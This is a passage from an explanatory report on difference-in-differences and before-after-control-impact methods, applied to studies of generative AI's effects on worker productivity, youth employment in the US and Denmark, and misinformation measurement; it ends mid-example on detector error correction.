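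If t is the time since the event, M the eventual effect, L the time it takes to reach half of M, and K the steepness of the S, the two curved shapes can be written as

levelling off: effect = M × t / (L + t)

delayed: effect = M × (t/L)^K / (1 + (t/L)^K)

Suppose M is −8 points, L is four quarters and K is 3. The table compares these curves with a step of −4 points and a line that falls by one point a quarter.

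| Shape | Quarter 1 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 8 | Quarter 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Straight line | −1 | −4 | −8 | −16 |
| Levelling off | −1.6 | −4 | −5.3 | −6.4 |
| Delayed | −0.1 | −4 | −7.1 | −7.9 |

A researcher who measures once, a year after the release, finds −4 in every case and cannot tell whether the damage is complete or will grow to −16 by four years after the release.

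In simulations, the method usually picked the curve that had generated the data, but it tended to pick a simpler one when the data were sparse and the true response was complex. A step that fits best after six months is therefore weak evidence that the effect has stopped growing. The method also assumes that the gap between the sites is flat before the event, so it does not correct for pre-trends.

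On the Methods Blog, Thiault (2017) describes applications to a marine protected area in French Polynesia and to the effect of a new highway on birds. A reserve or a highway stays much the same after it opens, but the effect of an AI tool may grow because more people are using it, the same people are using it better, or the provider has released a better model. Researchers can separate these explanations only if they record usage and model versions alongside the outcome.

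### Counting time from each unit's own start

If units adopt AI at different dates, researchers can count time from each unit's own adoption date. They estimate a separate effect for the month of adoption and each month after it, then show the estimates in order on an event-study plot. The plot can show a gradual effect without researchers having to assume its shape in advance.

Staggered adoption also helps with shocks that coincide with the event, since the timing of a recession is unlikely to match forty firms' separate adoption dates. Staggering is common. For example, contract reviews spread out the adoption of Copilot in Raymond and Dillon's study, and Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations first.

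Only early adopters have been exposed for long enough to appear in the later part of an event-study plot, which can make a constant effect seem to grow. Suppose AI immediately and permanently raises output by 4 per cent at early adopters and by 2 per cent at late adopters, and the data cover late adopters for only two months after they start. With equal numbers of each, the plot shows effects of 3, 3, 4 and 4 per cent over the first four months, although the effect did not grow at any firm. Plotting the two groups separately, or leaving out the months with data for only one group, avoids this problem.

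### Controls that already have the tool

Staggered data can also lead researchers into a worse error, which was built into the standard regression for years. Suppose two groups are the same size and their outcomes would not change without AI. The early group adopts AI in period 1, and its outcome rises by 1 in that period and by 2 more in period 2. The late group adopts in period 2, and its outcome rises by 1.

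| | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Late group | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From period 0 to period 1, the late group is a fair control, and the contrast is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. The late group gets AI between periods 1 and 2, so a researcher might use the early group as its control, which gives (1 − 0) − (3 − 1) = −1. This estimate is negative even though every effect in the table is positive, because the calculation subtracts the early group's continuing gains from AI as if they were background change.

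Economists usually analyse such data with a two-way fixed effects regression, which gives every unit its own level and every period its own common change:

Y = unit's level + period's common change + β × (1 if the unit is already exposed, otherwise 0) + error

Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed that β is a weighted average of every possible contrast between two groups over two spans of time. Larger groups and groups that adopt near the middle of the study get more weight. Goodman-Bacon (2019) noted in *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing* that every unit is a control in some of these contrasts, including those already treated.

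In the example there are only two contrasts, 1 and −1, and they have equal weight, so β is 0. The true average of the three effects (1 and 3 for the early group, 1 for the late group) is 1.67. The same result can be written in terms of the effects themselves:

β = (1 × 1) + (½ × 1) − (½ × 3) = 0

The early group's effect in period 2 has a negative weight, so a larger benefit to that group in that period lowers the estimate. If its second gain had been 3 instead of 2, β would have been −0.5.

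The error disappears if each effect stays constant after adoption. If the early group had gained 1 at adoption and nothing afterward, the contrast from period 1 to period 2 would have been (1 − 0) − (1 − 1) = 1, which is correct. Goodman-Bacon's conditions for reading β as a causal effect are therefore parallel trends and effects that don't change over time. The second is a strong assumption for a technology that people are still learning to use.

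### The repair, step by step

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018) avoid the problem in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* by using only unexposed units as controls. Suppose a third group never adopts AI, and background change adds 2 to every group in each period.

| | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Late group | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Never exposed | 0 | 2 | 4 |

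1. Sort the units by the date of their first exposure.
2. For each group, take the last period before its exposure as the baseline: period 0 for the early group and period 1 for the late group.
3. For each later period, subtract the change since that baseline among unexposed units from the group's own change. The early group's effect is 3 − 2 = 1 in period 1 and 7 − 4 = 3 in period 2. The late group's effect in period 2 is (5 − 2) − (4 − 2) = 1.
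4. Average these effects in the way that suits the question.

Averaging by time since adoption gives 1 in the first period of exposure and 3 in the second, which shows the effect growing. Averaging within each group gives 2 for the early group and 1 for the late group, which is useful if the units that gain most tend to adopt first. The simple average of all three effects is 1.67. The two-way regression gives 1 because it puts no weight on the early group's effect in period 2, the largest of the three.

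The method needs parallel trends for every group in every period after its exposure, and it assumes that an exposed unit stays exposed. A firm that cancels its licence violates that assumption, as did Italy's month without ChatGPT. If every unit eventually adopts, the method can use those that have not yet adopted as controls, but *Difference in Differences with Time-Varying Covariates* (2022) notes that no comparison group remains once all of them have adopted. An AI study's credible estimates can therefore end early, as they did for the comparison with non-users in Danish data.

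The method also treats exposure as all or nothing. A department where a tenth of the staff use a chatbot counts the same as one where everybody does, and a department that goes from a tenth to everybody counts as unchanged. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2021) extends Goodman-Bacon's decomposition to units that differ in both when they start and how much exposure they receive.

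Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, examined how often the old regression misleads in practice. With AI agents doing most of the work, Hull searched 16,094 records from ten economics journals and replicated 1,430 staggered-adoption estimates from 116 papers. Hull then compared the two-way regression with averaging in the style of Callaway and Sant'Anna and with imputation. Imputation fits the regression to unexposed observations only, uses it to predict what exposed units would have done without the event, and subtracts that prediction from what they did.

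| Compared with the two-way regression | Averaging | Imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates with the opposite sign | 14.9% | 12.0% |
| Opposite sign, and a statistically significant difference | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Average increase in the standard error | 40% | 9% |
| Chance that the regression is significant with the wrong sign | 2.4% | 0.7% |

Hull concludes that the problem may be less serious in practice than in theory, and the estimators that correct it are less precise. But on average 40 per cent of the units in Hull's sample were never exposed, and specifications with more such units had fewer reversals under imputation. Unexposed firms are becoming scarce in studies of AI, as they did in Raymond and Dillon's sample. Researchers who study AI should therefore report a modern estimator even if they prefer the regression, and imputation is only slightly less precise.

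### A chat assistant in a customer-support department

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) is the best-known staggered study of generative AI. It followed 5,172 customer-support workers, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software company. An assistant built on GPT, the family of models that later powered ChatGPT, read each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. The company gave the assistant to 1,636 of the workers, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter.

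The timing of access depended more on logistics than on performance. Agents first needed a three-hour training session, only two people ran the sessions, and the company had paid for a limited number of licences. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers wouldn't face long waits. The average share of a team with access rose from 5 per cent in October 2020 to about 70 per cent in January 2021.

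The company had records of each agent's work from before it deployed the assistant, so the same data can show what the simpler designs would have found. The outcome is the number of customer problems an agent resolves per hour.

| Comparison | Estimated gain per hour |
|---|---|
| Agents with the assistant against agents who never had it | 2.5 − 1.7 = 0.8 |
| Agents with the assistant against the same group beforehand | 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5 |
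| Regression that adjusts for month and location | 0.47 |
| Regression that also adjusts for each agent's own level and experience | 0.30 |

The last figure, a gain of 15 per cent, is the study's main result. The simpler comparisons overstate the gain because the agents who got the assistant were already better than the rest, and because agents improve with experience even without it.

On the event-study plot, productivity jumped in the first month, rose slightly in the second and then stayed level. For each agent, deployment was close to the step that Schwarz's assumption requires, although across the company it was gradual and took months. Researchers can sometimes make the step model fit by choosing units small enough to change all at once. Using already exposed units as controls also causes fairly little bias when effects are constant, and the newer estimators gave similar or somewhat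 larger gains.

Managers still chose who went first, and could have favoured strong or weak agents. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date when the first member of each agent's team got access instead of the agent's own. The estimate rose to 0.55. The results for speed barely changed, so the rise came from a larger effect on the share of problems that agents solved. This makes the direction of the effect more certain than its size. A randomised pilot in August 2020 found similar gains, but only 22 agents in it had the assistant, and the researchers had no record of who was in the control group.

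Spillover may also have exaggerated the gain. Customers went to whichever agent was free, so agents who worked faster with the assistant may have taken chats from colleagues without it. Unless customers were always waiting, this would have lowered the control group's output.

The effect varied widely with skill. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36 per cent more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing and the quality of their chats fell slightly. During outages of the assistant, agents stayed more productive than they had been before its introduction, especially those who had used it for longer. A study of a withdrawal, such as Italy's, may therefore underestimate the effect of introducing a tool.

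The study covers one company over several months, with no data on wages or hiring. It also concerns an early model that could only make suggestions, nearly two years before ChatGPT. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found gains for weaker agents. The lowest-ranked fifth of agents responded about 12 per cent faster when they used AI, but the top fifth responded about 9 per cent more slowly, and their customers were more likely to get back in touch within ten minutes.

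## Effects on employment

Economists have used payroll files, tax registers and household surveys to estimate AI's effect on employment. Their estimates range from no measurable effect to a 19 per cent shortfall of young workers in exposed occupations. Nearly all come from BACI designs, whether or not the researchers use that name. Some researchers measure exposure by potential use of AI and others by actual adoption, which requires data on which firms or workers use it.

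### Young workers in American payrolls

The 19 per cent figure comes from the August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first released a year earlier. They used ADP's payroll records for a fixed set of firms, which employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into quintiles using GPT-4 ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to language models.

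The units are occupations, and the baseline is November 2022. The impact group is workers aged 22 to 25 in the two quintiles of occupations most exposed to AI, which include software developers and customer-support staff. The control group is workers of the same age in the other three quintiles. By June 2026 employment had fallen about 11 per cent in the impact group and grown about 10 per cent in the control group.

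If both groups start at 1.00, the BACI contrast is (0.89 − 1.00) − (1.10 − 1.00) = −0.21, or −21 percentage points. The headline figure of 19 per cent is the proportional shortfall. The exposed group would have reached 1.10 if it had kept pace with the other group, and 0.89/1.10 = 0.81. This ratio corresponds to the contrast on the log scale.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sum up their results as six facts:

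1. Payrolls show no widespread job loss. Total employment at these firms rose about 6 per cent from November 2022 to June 2026, and about 4 per cent in the most exposed quintile.
2. Young workers in exposed occupations are 19 per cent short of where they would be had they kept pace. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
3. The gap has widened steadily, from 15 per cent in July 2025.
4. It comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations have not been leaving their jobs more often.
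5. The declines are in occupations where people mostly have AI do the task for them, judging by Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising.
6. Base pay has hardly diverged. The data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up more of the pay in exposed jobs.

Older workers in exposed occupations were not hurt. This is a check on the design, because a slump in those occupations should have hurt older workers as well as younger ones. But a hiring freeze mostly hurts people looking for a first job, so the check cannot separate AI from other causes of a freeze.

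Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these "descriptive facts" and state that they do not estimate a causal effect of AI. They also ran a regression with about 600 occupations as units instead of millions of workers, which avoids the worst pseudoreplication. In that regression, employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed quintile fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed (standard error 3.6).

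### From 13 to 16 to 19 per cent

The three headline figures do not show a trend, because the third was calculated differently. The first version gave 13 per cent, from data to July 2025. A few months later, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported 16 per cent, from data to September. Both came from a regression that compares more and less exposed young workers in the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of any shock that cuts a firm's hiring in every occupation. The 19 per cent is the simple ratio, without that adjustment. That ratio rose from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent eleven months later.

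The stated reason for the switch is that the ratio requires no modelling choices. The within-firm estimates had also proved fragile. About 30 per cent of the workers in the file have no job title. For the 2026 version, the team filled in missing occupations from workers' own records where they could, improved the match between ADP's job codes and the exposure ratings, and then reran the original regression. The estimates below are in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes.

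| Within-firm estimate, ages 22–25 | Most exposed quintile | Second most exposed quintile |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 release | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| Same sample rules, data to June 2026 | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| Looser sample rules, data to June 2026 | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

The estimate for the second most exposed quintile held up, but the estimate for the most exposed quintile halved and is no longer significant under the original rules. If AI caused the decline, employment would be expected to fall most in the most exposed jobs. Within firms it does not, though the difference between the two quintiles could be due to chance.

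### Interest rates and the spring of 2022

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, argued that the decline began too early for AI to be its main cause. They were responding to the 16 per cent version. Almost half of the fall among young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023. Firms could build ChatGPT's model into their own software only from March 2023, and the business edition, with its security guarantees, came out in August. Companies across the country are unlikely to have redesigned their work by June around a tool that often made things up.

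Iscenko and Curto Millet's second piece of evidence is an earlier turning point. In 238 million American job adverts, vacancies in the quintile most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. About 38 per cent of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance or professional services, against less than 2 per cent in the least exposed. They consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital. If so, the rise in interest rates affected the control group less than the exposed group.

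Grouping workers by age can also mislead. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and stops hiring for a year without laying anyone off. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because each gains as many workers from the group below as it loses. A general hiring freeze can therefore look like an effect specific to young workers. The BACI contrast removes this bias if the freeze is equally deep in both groups of occupations, but job adverts suggest that it was deeper in the exposed ones. Adverts for junior and senior posts in those occupations also fell roughly in parallel, whereas a technology that replaces juniors should reduce junior adverts more.

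Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). To address interest rates, they used an existing measure of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rate changes. Exposed occupations were less sensitive on average, since the most sensitive jobs are in fields such as construction. The gap between exposed and less exposed young workers appeared in occupations both above and below the median sensitivity. In the August version, adjusting for interest-rate sensitivity moves the estimate from −17.9 to −17.8 points.

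That is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, but the measure comes from rate changes before 2020, mostly reflects goods-producing industries, and does not show whether young workers are more sensitive than their older colleagues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that it may imperfectly capture the effect of the 2022 rate rises on office work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 in the within-firm comparison, and they attribute the earlier fall at least partly to factors other than AI. The 19 per cent decline is measured from November 2022 and does not subtract firm-wide shocks, so by their account AI probably did not cause all of it.

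The August version also argues against interest rates as the explanation because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a single lasting cut in hiring takes years to have its full effect on employment in a four-year age band. If everyone entered an occupation at 22 and stayed, a lasting 20 per cent drop in hiring in spring 2022 would keep reducing employment in the band until spring 2026.

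| Years since hiring fell | Smaller cohorts among the four | Employment, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −5% |
| 2 | 2 | −10% |
| 3 | 3 | −15% |
| 4 | 4 | −20% |

A single event in 2022 can therefore produce a steadily widening gap. But hiring in exposed occupations would have had to stay low for four years, and interest rates have since fallen, so a rate shock alone is not a fully convincing explanation either.

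### What the August revision concedes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report three weaknesses in the revision. The first is the trend before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed occupations, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile rose about 13 points from 2018–19 to mid-2020, then fell about 30. They attribute 13 points of the fall to the end of the pandemic boom and the remaining 17 to later causes, because the gap had returned to its 2018–19 level by November 2022.

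On average, the gap closed about as fast before ChatGPT as it opened afterwards. The fall was 13 points over the roughly 29 months from mid-2020, or about 0.45 points a month, and 17 points over the next 43 months, or about 0.4 points a month. A researcher who extended the earlier trend in a straight line would therefore find no effect of AI. The case for an effect depends on the earlier fall having been only the end of the pandemic boom.

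The second weakness is that the estimate depends on whether it is adjusted for education. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves it from −18 to −9 points, which is only marginally significant (the standard error is 5.3). Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well brings it to −8, which is no longer significant. If the pandemic damaged students' skills, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason, education is a confounder and the smaller estimate is better. But if language models are good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, education is part of how AI affects employment, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the education adjustment as a range.

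The data can only partly separate these interpretations, because exposure and education are so closely correlated. In every occupation in the least exposed quintile, at most 35 per cent of workers have a degree. Among occupations with few graduates, the most exposed shrank while the least exposed grew, which education cannot explain. Where many workers are graduates, employment of young workers fell in both more and less exposed occupations, and exposure made less difference.

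Third, the gap is much smaller outside ADP's data. Researchers can make the same comparison for 2022 to 2024 using the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau.

| Most exposed minus least exposed quintile, 2022–24 | ADP | Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 points | −2.2 points (−5.5 to +1.1) |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points (−35.3 to −7.2) |
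| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points (+10.4 to +38.6) |

The ADP data and the survey agree on white-collar industries but disagree on schools, hospitals and government. Some of the disagreement may come from the survey, since the Census Bureau changed its population weights in 2024, and the overall gap without weights is −4.7 points. But ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and the sample contains only firms that survived, so young people they didn't hire may have found work at smaller or newer firms. The 19 per cent figure is best read as a finding about established firms, mostly about their office jobs.

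### Unemployed graduates

If employers had shut young people out of exposed occupations altogether, unemployment among new graduates should have risen. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this with the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. Their impact group is people aged 22 to 25 who have a bachelor's degree and are no longer studying. The control groups are older graduates and young people without a degree. The after period is the summer of 2026, which they think may be the first when enough employers used AI for an effect to show, and the baseline is the previous four years.

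Unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared summers with summers. The rate in summer 2026 did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers or relative to either control group. Official unemployment counts only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks, so they also added the "sidelined unemployed", graduates who say they want a job but aren't searching. Including this group raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment rose more in occupations that allow remote work.

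This result is compatible with the payroll data. A computer-science graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a warehouse counts as employed, but would show up in ADP's file as one fewer programmer and one more warehouse worker. Fairlie and Wu also compare 2026 with a four-year baseline that already includes any effect AI had on graduates between 2023 and 2025, so they could detect only a recent worsening. The survey is also small for this purpose, and when Brynjolfsson's team tried their own age-by-occupation comparison on it, the results were very noisy.

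### Firms that adopted AI

All the American comparisons above rely on potential use of AI. ADP removes the names of the firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot look up which ones adopted it. Danish researchers can, because Statistics Denmark regularly surveys firms about AI, and did so even in the year Eurostat dropped the question. The researchers can link the answers to a register of every wage payment in the country.

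*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, used this link to follow firms that first reported using AI in 2023. The control group is firms in the same industry that reported no AI use. Adopters were larger and had more staff in exposed occupations, so the paper does not compare the two groups' employment directly. It extends each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022, measures how far the firm later departs from it, and subtracts the non-adopters' departure from the adopters'. Adopters were about 6 per cent below their own extended trend after two years and 11 per cent below by late 2025.

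The whole decline in employment came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which ended up about 15 per cent below trend, while larger adopters stayed on trend. The smaller adopters hired less but did not lay off more staff. Across adopters, employment fell 25 per cent below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7 per cent below trend in other occupations, with the largest declines among young university graduates. Wages did not respond to adoption.

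The weak point is the assumption that earlier trends would have continued. Suppose adopters grew 6 per cent a year in 2021–22 and non-adopters 2 per cent, and that adopters would have slowed to 2 per cent anyway as the post-pandemic boom ended. After three years the adopters would be about 11 per cent below their old path even if AI had no effect, and the gap would have widened steadily, as the observed one did. Both groups followed their trends closely before 2023, but this does not show that the trends would have continued, since they were fitted to those same months. The concentration in exposed occupations is better evidence that AI had an effect, although firms had also hired heavily for many of those jobs during the boom. Bonin and colleagues do not claim a causal effect, and point out that a firm's choice to use AI and its staffing plans probably come from the same strategy.

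The study uses firms that adopted AI in 2023 because later adopters have no good control group. The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15 per cent in 2023 to 43 per cent in 2025, and Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) reports 59 per cent by September 2026. By 2025 the remaining non-users were too unusual to show what adopters would have done without AI.

The bank found no clear effect on total Danish employment. According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), its governor, Signe Krogstrup, took this to mean that people the adopters would otherwise have hired had found jobs elsewhere. If some of them joined firms in the control group, that spillover makes the 11 per cent estimate too large. Industries more exposed to AI did lose jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that pattern to adoption. The rest arises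 because those industries contain more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI.

### The Danish null result

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) reached a different answer with the same wage registers in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, the latest version of their paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, from accountants to teachers. They asked whether the workers used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it, then linked the answers to earnings and hours up to December 2024.

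"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" compares chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that did not, using November 2022 as the baseline. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 per cent more than similar non-users. A control-impact design would have counted this gap as an effect of chatbots, but it was just as large before ChatGPT existed. The difference-in-differences estimates for earnings and hours are close to zero, and the confidence intervals rule out average effects above 2 per cent. Total employment, hiring and the share of young staff changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not.

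The method detected a change in one outcome, so its estimates of zero effect on the others are not simply due to low sensitivity. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation since November 2022, and those who switched tended to move into better-paid work.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as in the United States. But the fall was no larger at workplaces that had adopted chatbots. This is the most direct evidence against the view that AI use by employers had caused the decline by the end of 2024.

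The comparison dilutes any effect of chatbot use because many workers in the control group also used chatbots. Where employers took no initiative, 41 per cent of workers had used one at work, compared with 76 per cent where the employer encouraged it. If AI changes employment only through staff who use it, dividing the 2 per cent bound by the difference of 0.35 gives a bound of nearly 6 per cent for going from no use to universal use. The design would also miss any cut in hiring by firms that expected AI but had not adopted it, as Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge. They call the effect on non-adopters the "missing intercept" and argue that it is small, since adopters can affect other firms' workers only by changing their own pay or hiring, and they had changed neither. That argument applies to spillovers from adopters, but not to non-adopters who act on their own expectations.

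Humlum and Vestergaard's shorter follow-up doesn't fully explain why the two Danish studies disagree. Their data end about two years after ChatGPT's launch, when Bonin and colleagues' adopters were already about 6 per cent below trend. The studies also define adopters differently. Bonin and colleagues count firms that reported AI use in 2023, while Humlum and Vestergaard count workplaces whose staff said in late 2024 that their employer encouraged chatbots. The studies' different treatment of earlier growth could matter most. Bonin and colleagues extend each firm's own trend for three years, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard mainly compare groups against a fixed month and use a common trend for all adopters in their pooled estimates.

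### Seniors gain, juniors stand still

The share of young workers can also fall because senior employment grows, which was the main reason it fell at the foreign affiliates in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*. For example, if a firm with 40 junior and 60 senior staff adds 10 seniors, the junior share drops from 40 to about 36 per cent although no junior has lost a job. The paper finds suggestive evidence that total employment at these affiliates rose slightly. It also finds that senior staff moved towards exposed occupations, while juniors may have moved away from them, though the estimates for juniors are less certain. A falling junior share is therefore poor evidence of displacement unless the researcher also reports the number of juniors.

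*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three. The survey has no control group, so the answers depend on each executive's own idea of what would have happened without AI. An executive who left two vacancies open in a slow year may not know whether AI was the reason.

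### Why the results differ

| Study | Impact group | Control group | Baseline | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US payrolls | Ages 22–25 in exposed occupations | Ages 22–25 in other occupations | November 2022 | −19% employment by June 2026 |
| Fairlie and Wu, US household survey | Recent graduates | Older graduates; young non-graduates | Previous four years | No significant rise in unemployment, summer 2026 |
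| Bonin and colleagues, Danish registers | Firms that adopted AI in 2023 | Firms reporting no AI use | Each firm's 2021–22 trend | −11% employment by late 2025 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Danish registers | Chatbot users; workplaces that encourage use | Non-users; workplaces that do not | November 2022 | About zero by December 2024 |
| *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, 41 countries | Foreign affiliates of adopters | Similar affiliates of other companies | Before the company adopted | Lower junior share, mainly from senior growth |

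Some of these results appear to conflict only because they describe different people. In ADP's data, of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed quintiles and 43 were in other jobs. By June 2026 those numbers were about 51 and 47, so total employment of young workers had fallen by only 2 per cent. The 19 per cent shortfall equals about 12 missing jobs per 100 young workers. Since that age group is less than a tenth of the sample, this is at most about 1.2 per cent of all jobs. A study of workers of all ages with a 2 per cent margin of error would not detect it.

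The 12 missing jobs are also a relative figure, calculated on the assumption that the less exposed jobs would have grown by 10 per cent anyway. If young people took those jobs because they couldn't get exposed ones, some of the growth is spillover. The exposed occupations then lost between 6 and 12 jobs per 100 young workers, depending on how much of the growth is spillover.

Exposed occupations can lose young workers for reasons unrelated to AI. A study based on potential use includes those losses in its estimate, while a study based on adoption may not. Employers who have not yet adopted AI can also stop hiring because they expect to adopt it, and a study based on adoption treats those cuts as part of the background trend. A decline that appears only in studies based on potential use, as in Denmark in 2024, is therefore consistent with either a slump unrelated to AI or a hiring freeze in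 anticipation of it.

### Data that would decide

The competing explanations do predict different things about where and when young workers lose ground.

| Explanation | Which firms | When |
|---|---|---|
| Firms use AI for work that juniors did | Adopters, in exposed occupations | After each firm's own adoption date, and more with heavier use |
| Firms expect AI and stop hiring | Adopters and non-adopters | Before adoption, or without it |
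| Higher interest rates | Firms sensitive to borrowing costs, whether or not they use AI | From 2022, fading once rates fall |
| Fewer openings for graduates generally | Occupations with many graduates, exposed or not | No change at the adoption date |

Separating them requires a single file with every worker's age, occupation and employer each month, and the date each employer began to use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' ideal data set would provide most of this, with high-frequency records of all employment that include age and occupation codes. It would cover the small and new firms missing from ADP's sample, and would show where people went when an exposed employer didn't hire them. The adoption dates would have to come from elsewhere. As a rough substitute for those dates, they grouped American states by how much their workers use Claude. Employment of young people in the most exposed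 quintile fell most in the states with the heaviest use, by about 19 per cent. But those states may differ in many other ways, so this adds little to the national comparison.

Denmark already has most of what is needed, and the cheapest useful step would be to run both Danish designs on the same firms over the same months. If Humlum and Vestergaard's method still gives an estimate of zero in data through late 2025, the 11 per cent estimate probably comes from extending the boom-year trends. If their method gives a negative estimate, the effect was real and arrived after their data ended. Asking firms about planned as well as current use would help to identify those that cut hiring in anticipation. Using adoption dates that firms did not choose, as Raymond and Dillon did with contract reviews for Copilot, would address the objection that firms shrink and adopt AI as parts of the same plan.

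## Effects on misinformation

Nobody keeps a register of false content comparable to the job counts available to economists who study AI and employment. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harm that generative AI might do to public information. Only nine claimed to measure an impact, and all nine relied on one-off surveys or laboratory experiments on narrow topics, such as whether people can tell AI-made content from human-made content.

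Lai and colleagues also held a workshop where 16 investigators and researchers worked through seven feared scenarios, including scams and election interference. They arrived at four questions that a study has to answer:

1. How will it detect that AI made a piece of content? Six of the seven scenarios depended on this.
2. What is the baseline?
3. Is the system controlled, like a hospital or court that keeps records, or sprawling, like a democracy?
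4. What else affects the outcome, and how will the study account for it?

The second and fourth questions correspond to the "before" and the "control" in a BACI design. The first question is mostly not a problem for employment studies, because payroll records give a correct count of workers whether or not AI took over their tasks.

A baseline from before generative AI is easier to find for fraud than for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. Fraud is illegal and costs its victims money, so authorities were already recording losses. Victims can also often confirm afterwards whether a voice or video was fake. Influence operations are known mostly from unsystematic case studies. The number of known cases depends on how hard investigators look, so a rise since 2022 would not show that there are more operations.

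Some questions need two baselines. For example, to learn whether AI-fabricated papers are eroding trust in science, Lai and colleagues would need past rates of rejected and retracted papers and repeated polls on how reliable people think scientific articles are.

### Three outcomes

A claim that AI worsens misinformation can refer to the amount of false content AI produces, the number of people who see it, or its effect on beliefs and trust. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* between a system's tendency to produce false statements, whether people are misled, and the effects on society.

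| Outcome | What to measure | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | AI-made share of false posts or pages, corrected for detection errors | The same kinds of pages before 2022, and places where AI tools arrived later |
| Views | Share of viewed posts that are false, from a sample weighted by views | Platforms or languages before and after a tool arrives |
| Beliefs and trust | Answers from the same people in repeated surveys | People in places that do not have the tool yet |

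A rise in one measure of misinformation does not necessarily cause a rise in another. A network of websites can publish a million false articles that hardly anyone reads. People can also use AI to make false posts they would otherwise have made by hand, which raises the AI-made share but not the total.

### What a worsening detector hides

A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-made items that it flags. Its specificity is the share of human-made items that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged items include both correct and false alarms, so

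observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the true share of AI-made items doubles between two waves of measurement, but the detector catches text from newer models less often. Its specificity stays at 0.98.

| | First wave | Second wave |
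|---|---|---|
| True share | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| AI-made items flagged, as a share of all items | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| Human-made items flagged, as a share of all items | 1.9% | 1.9% |
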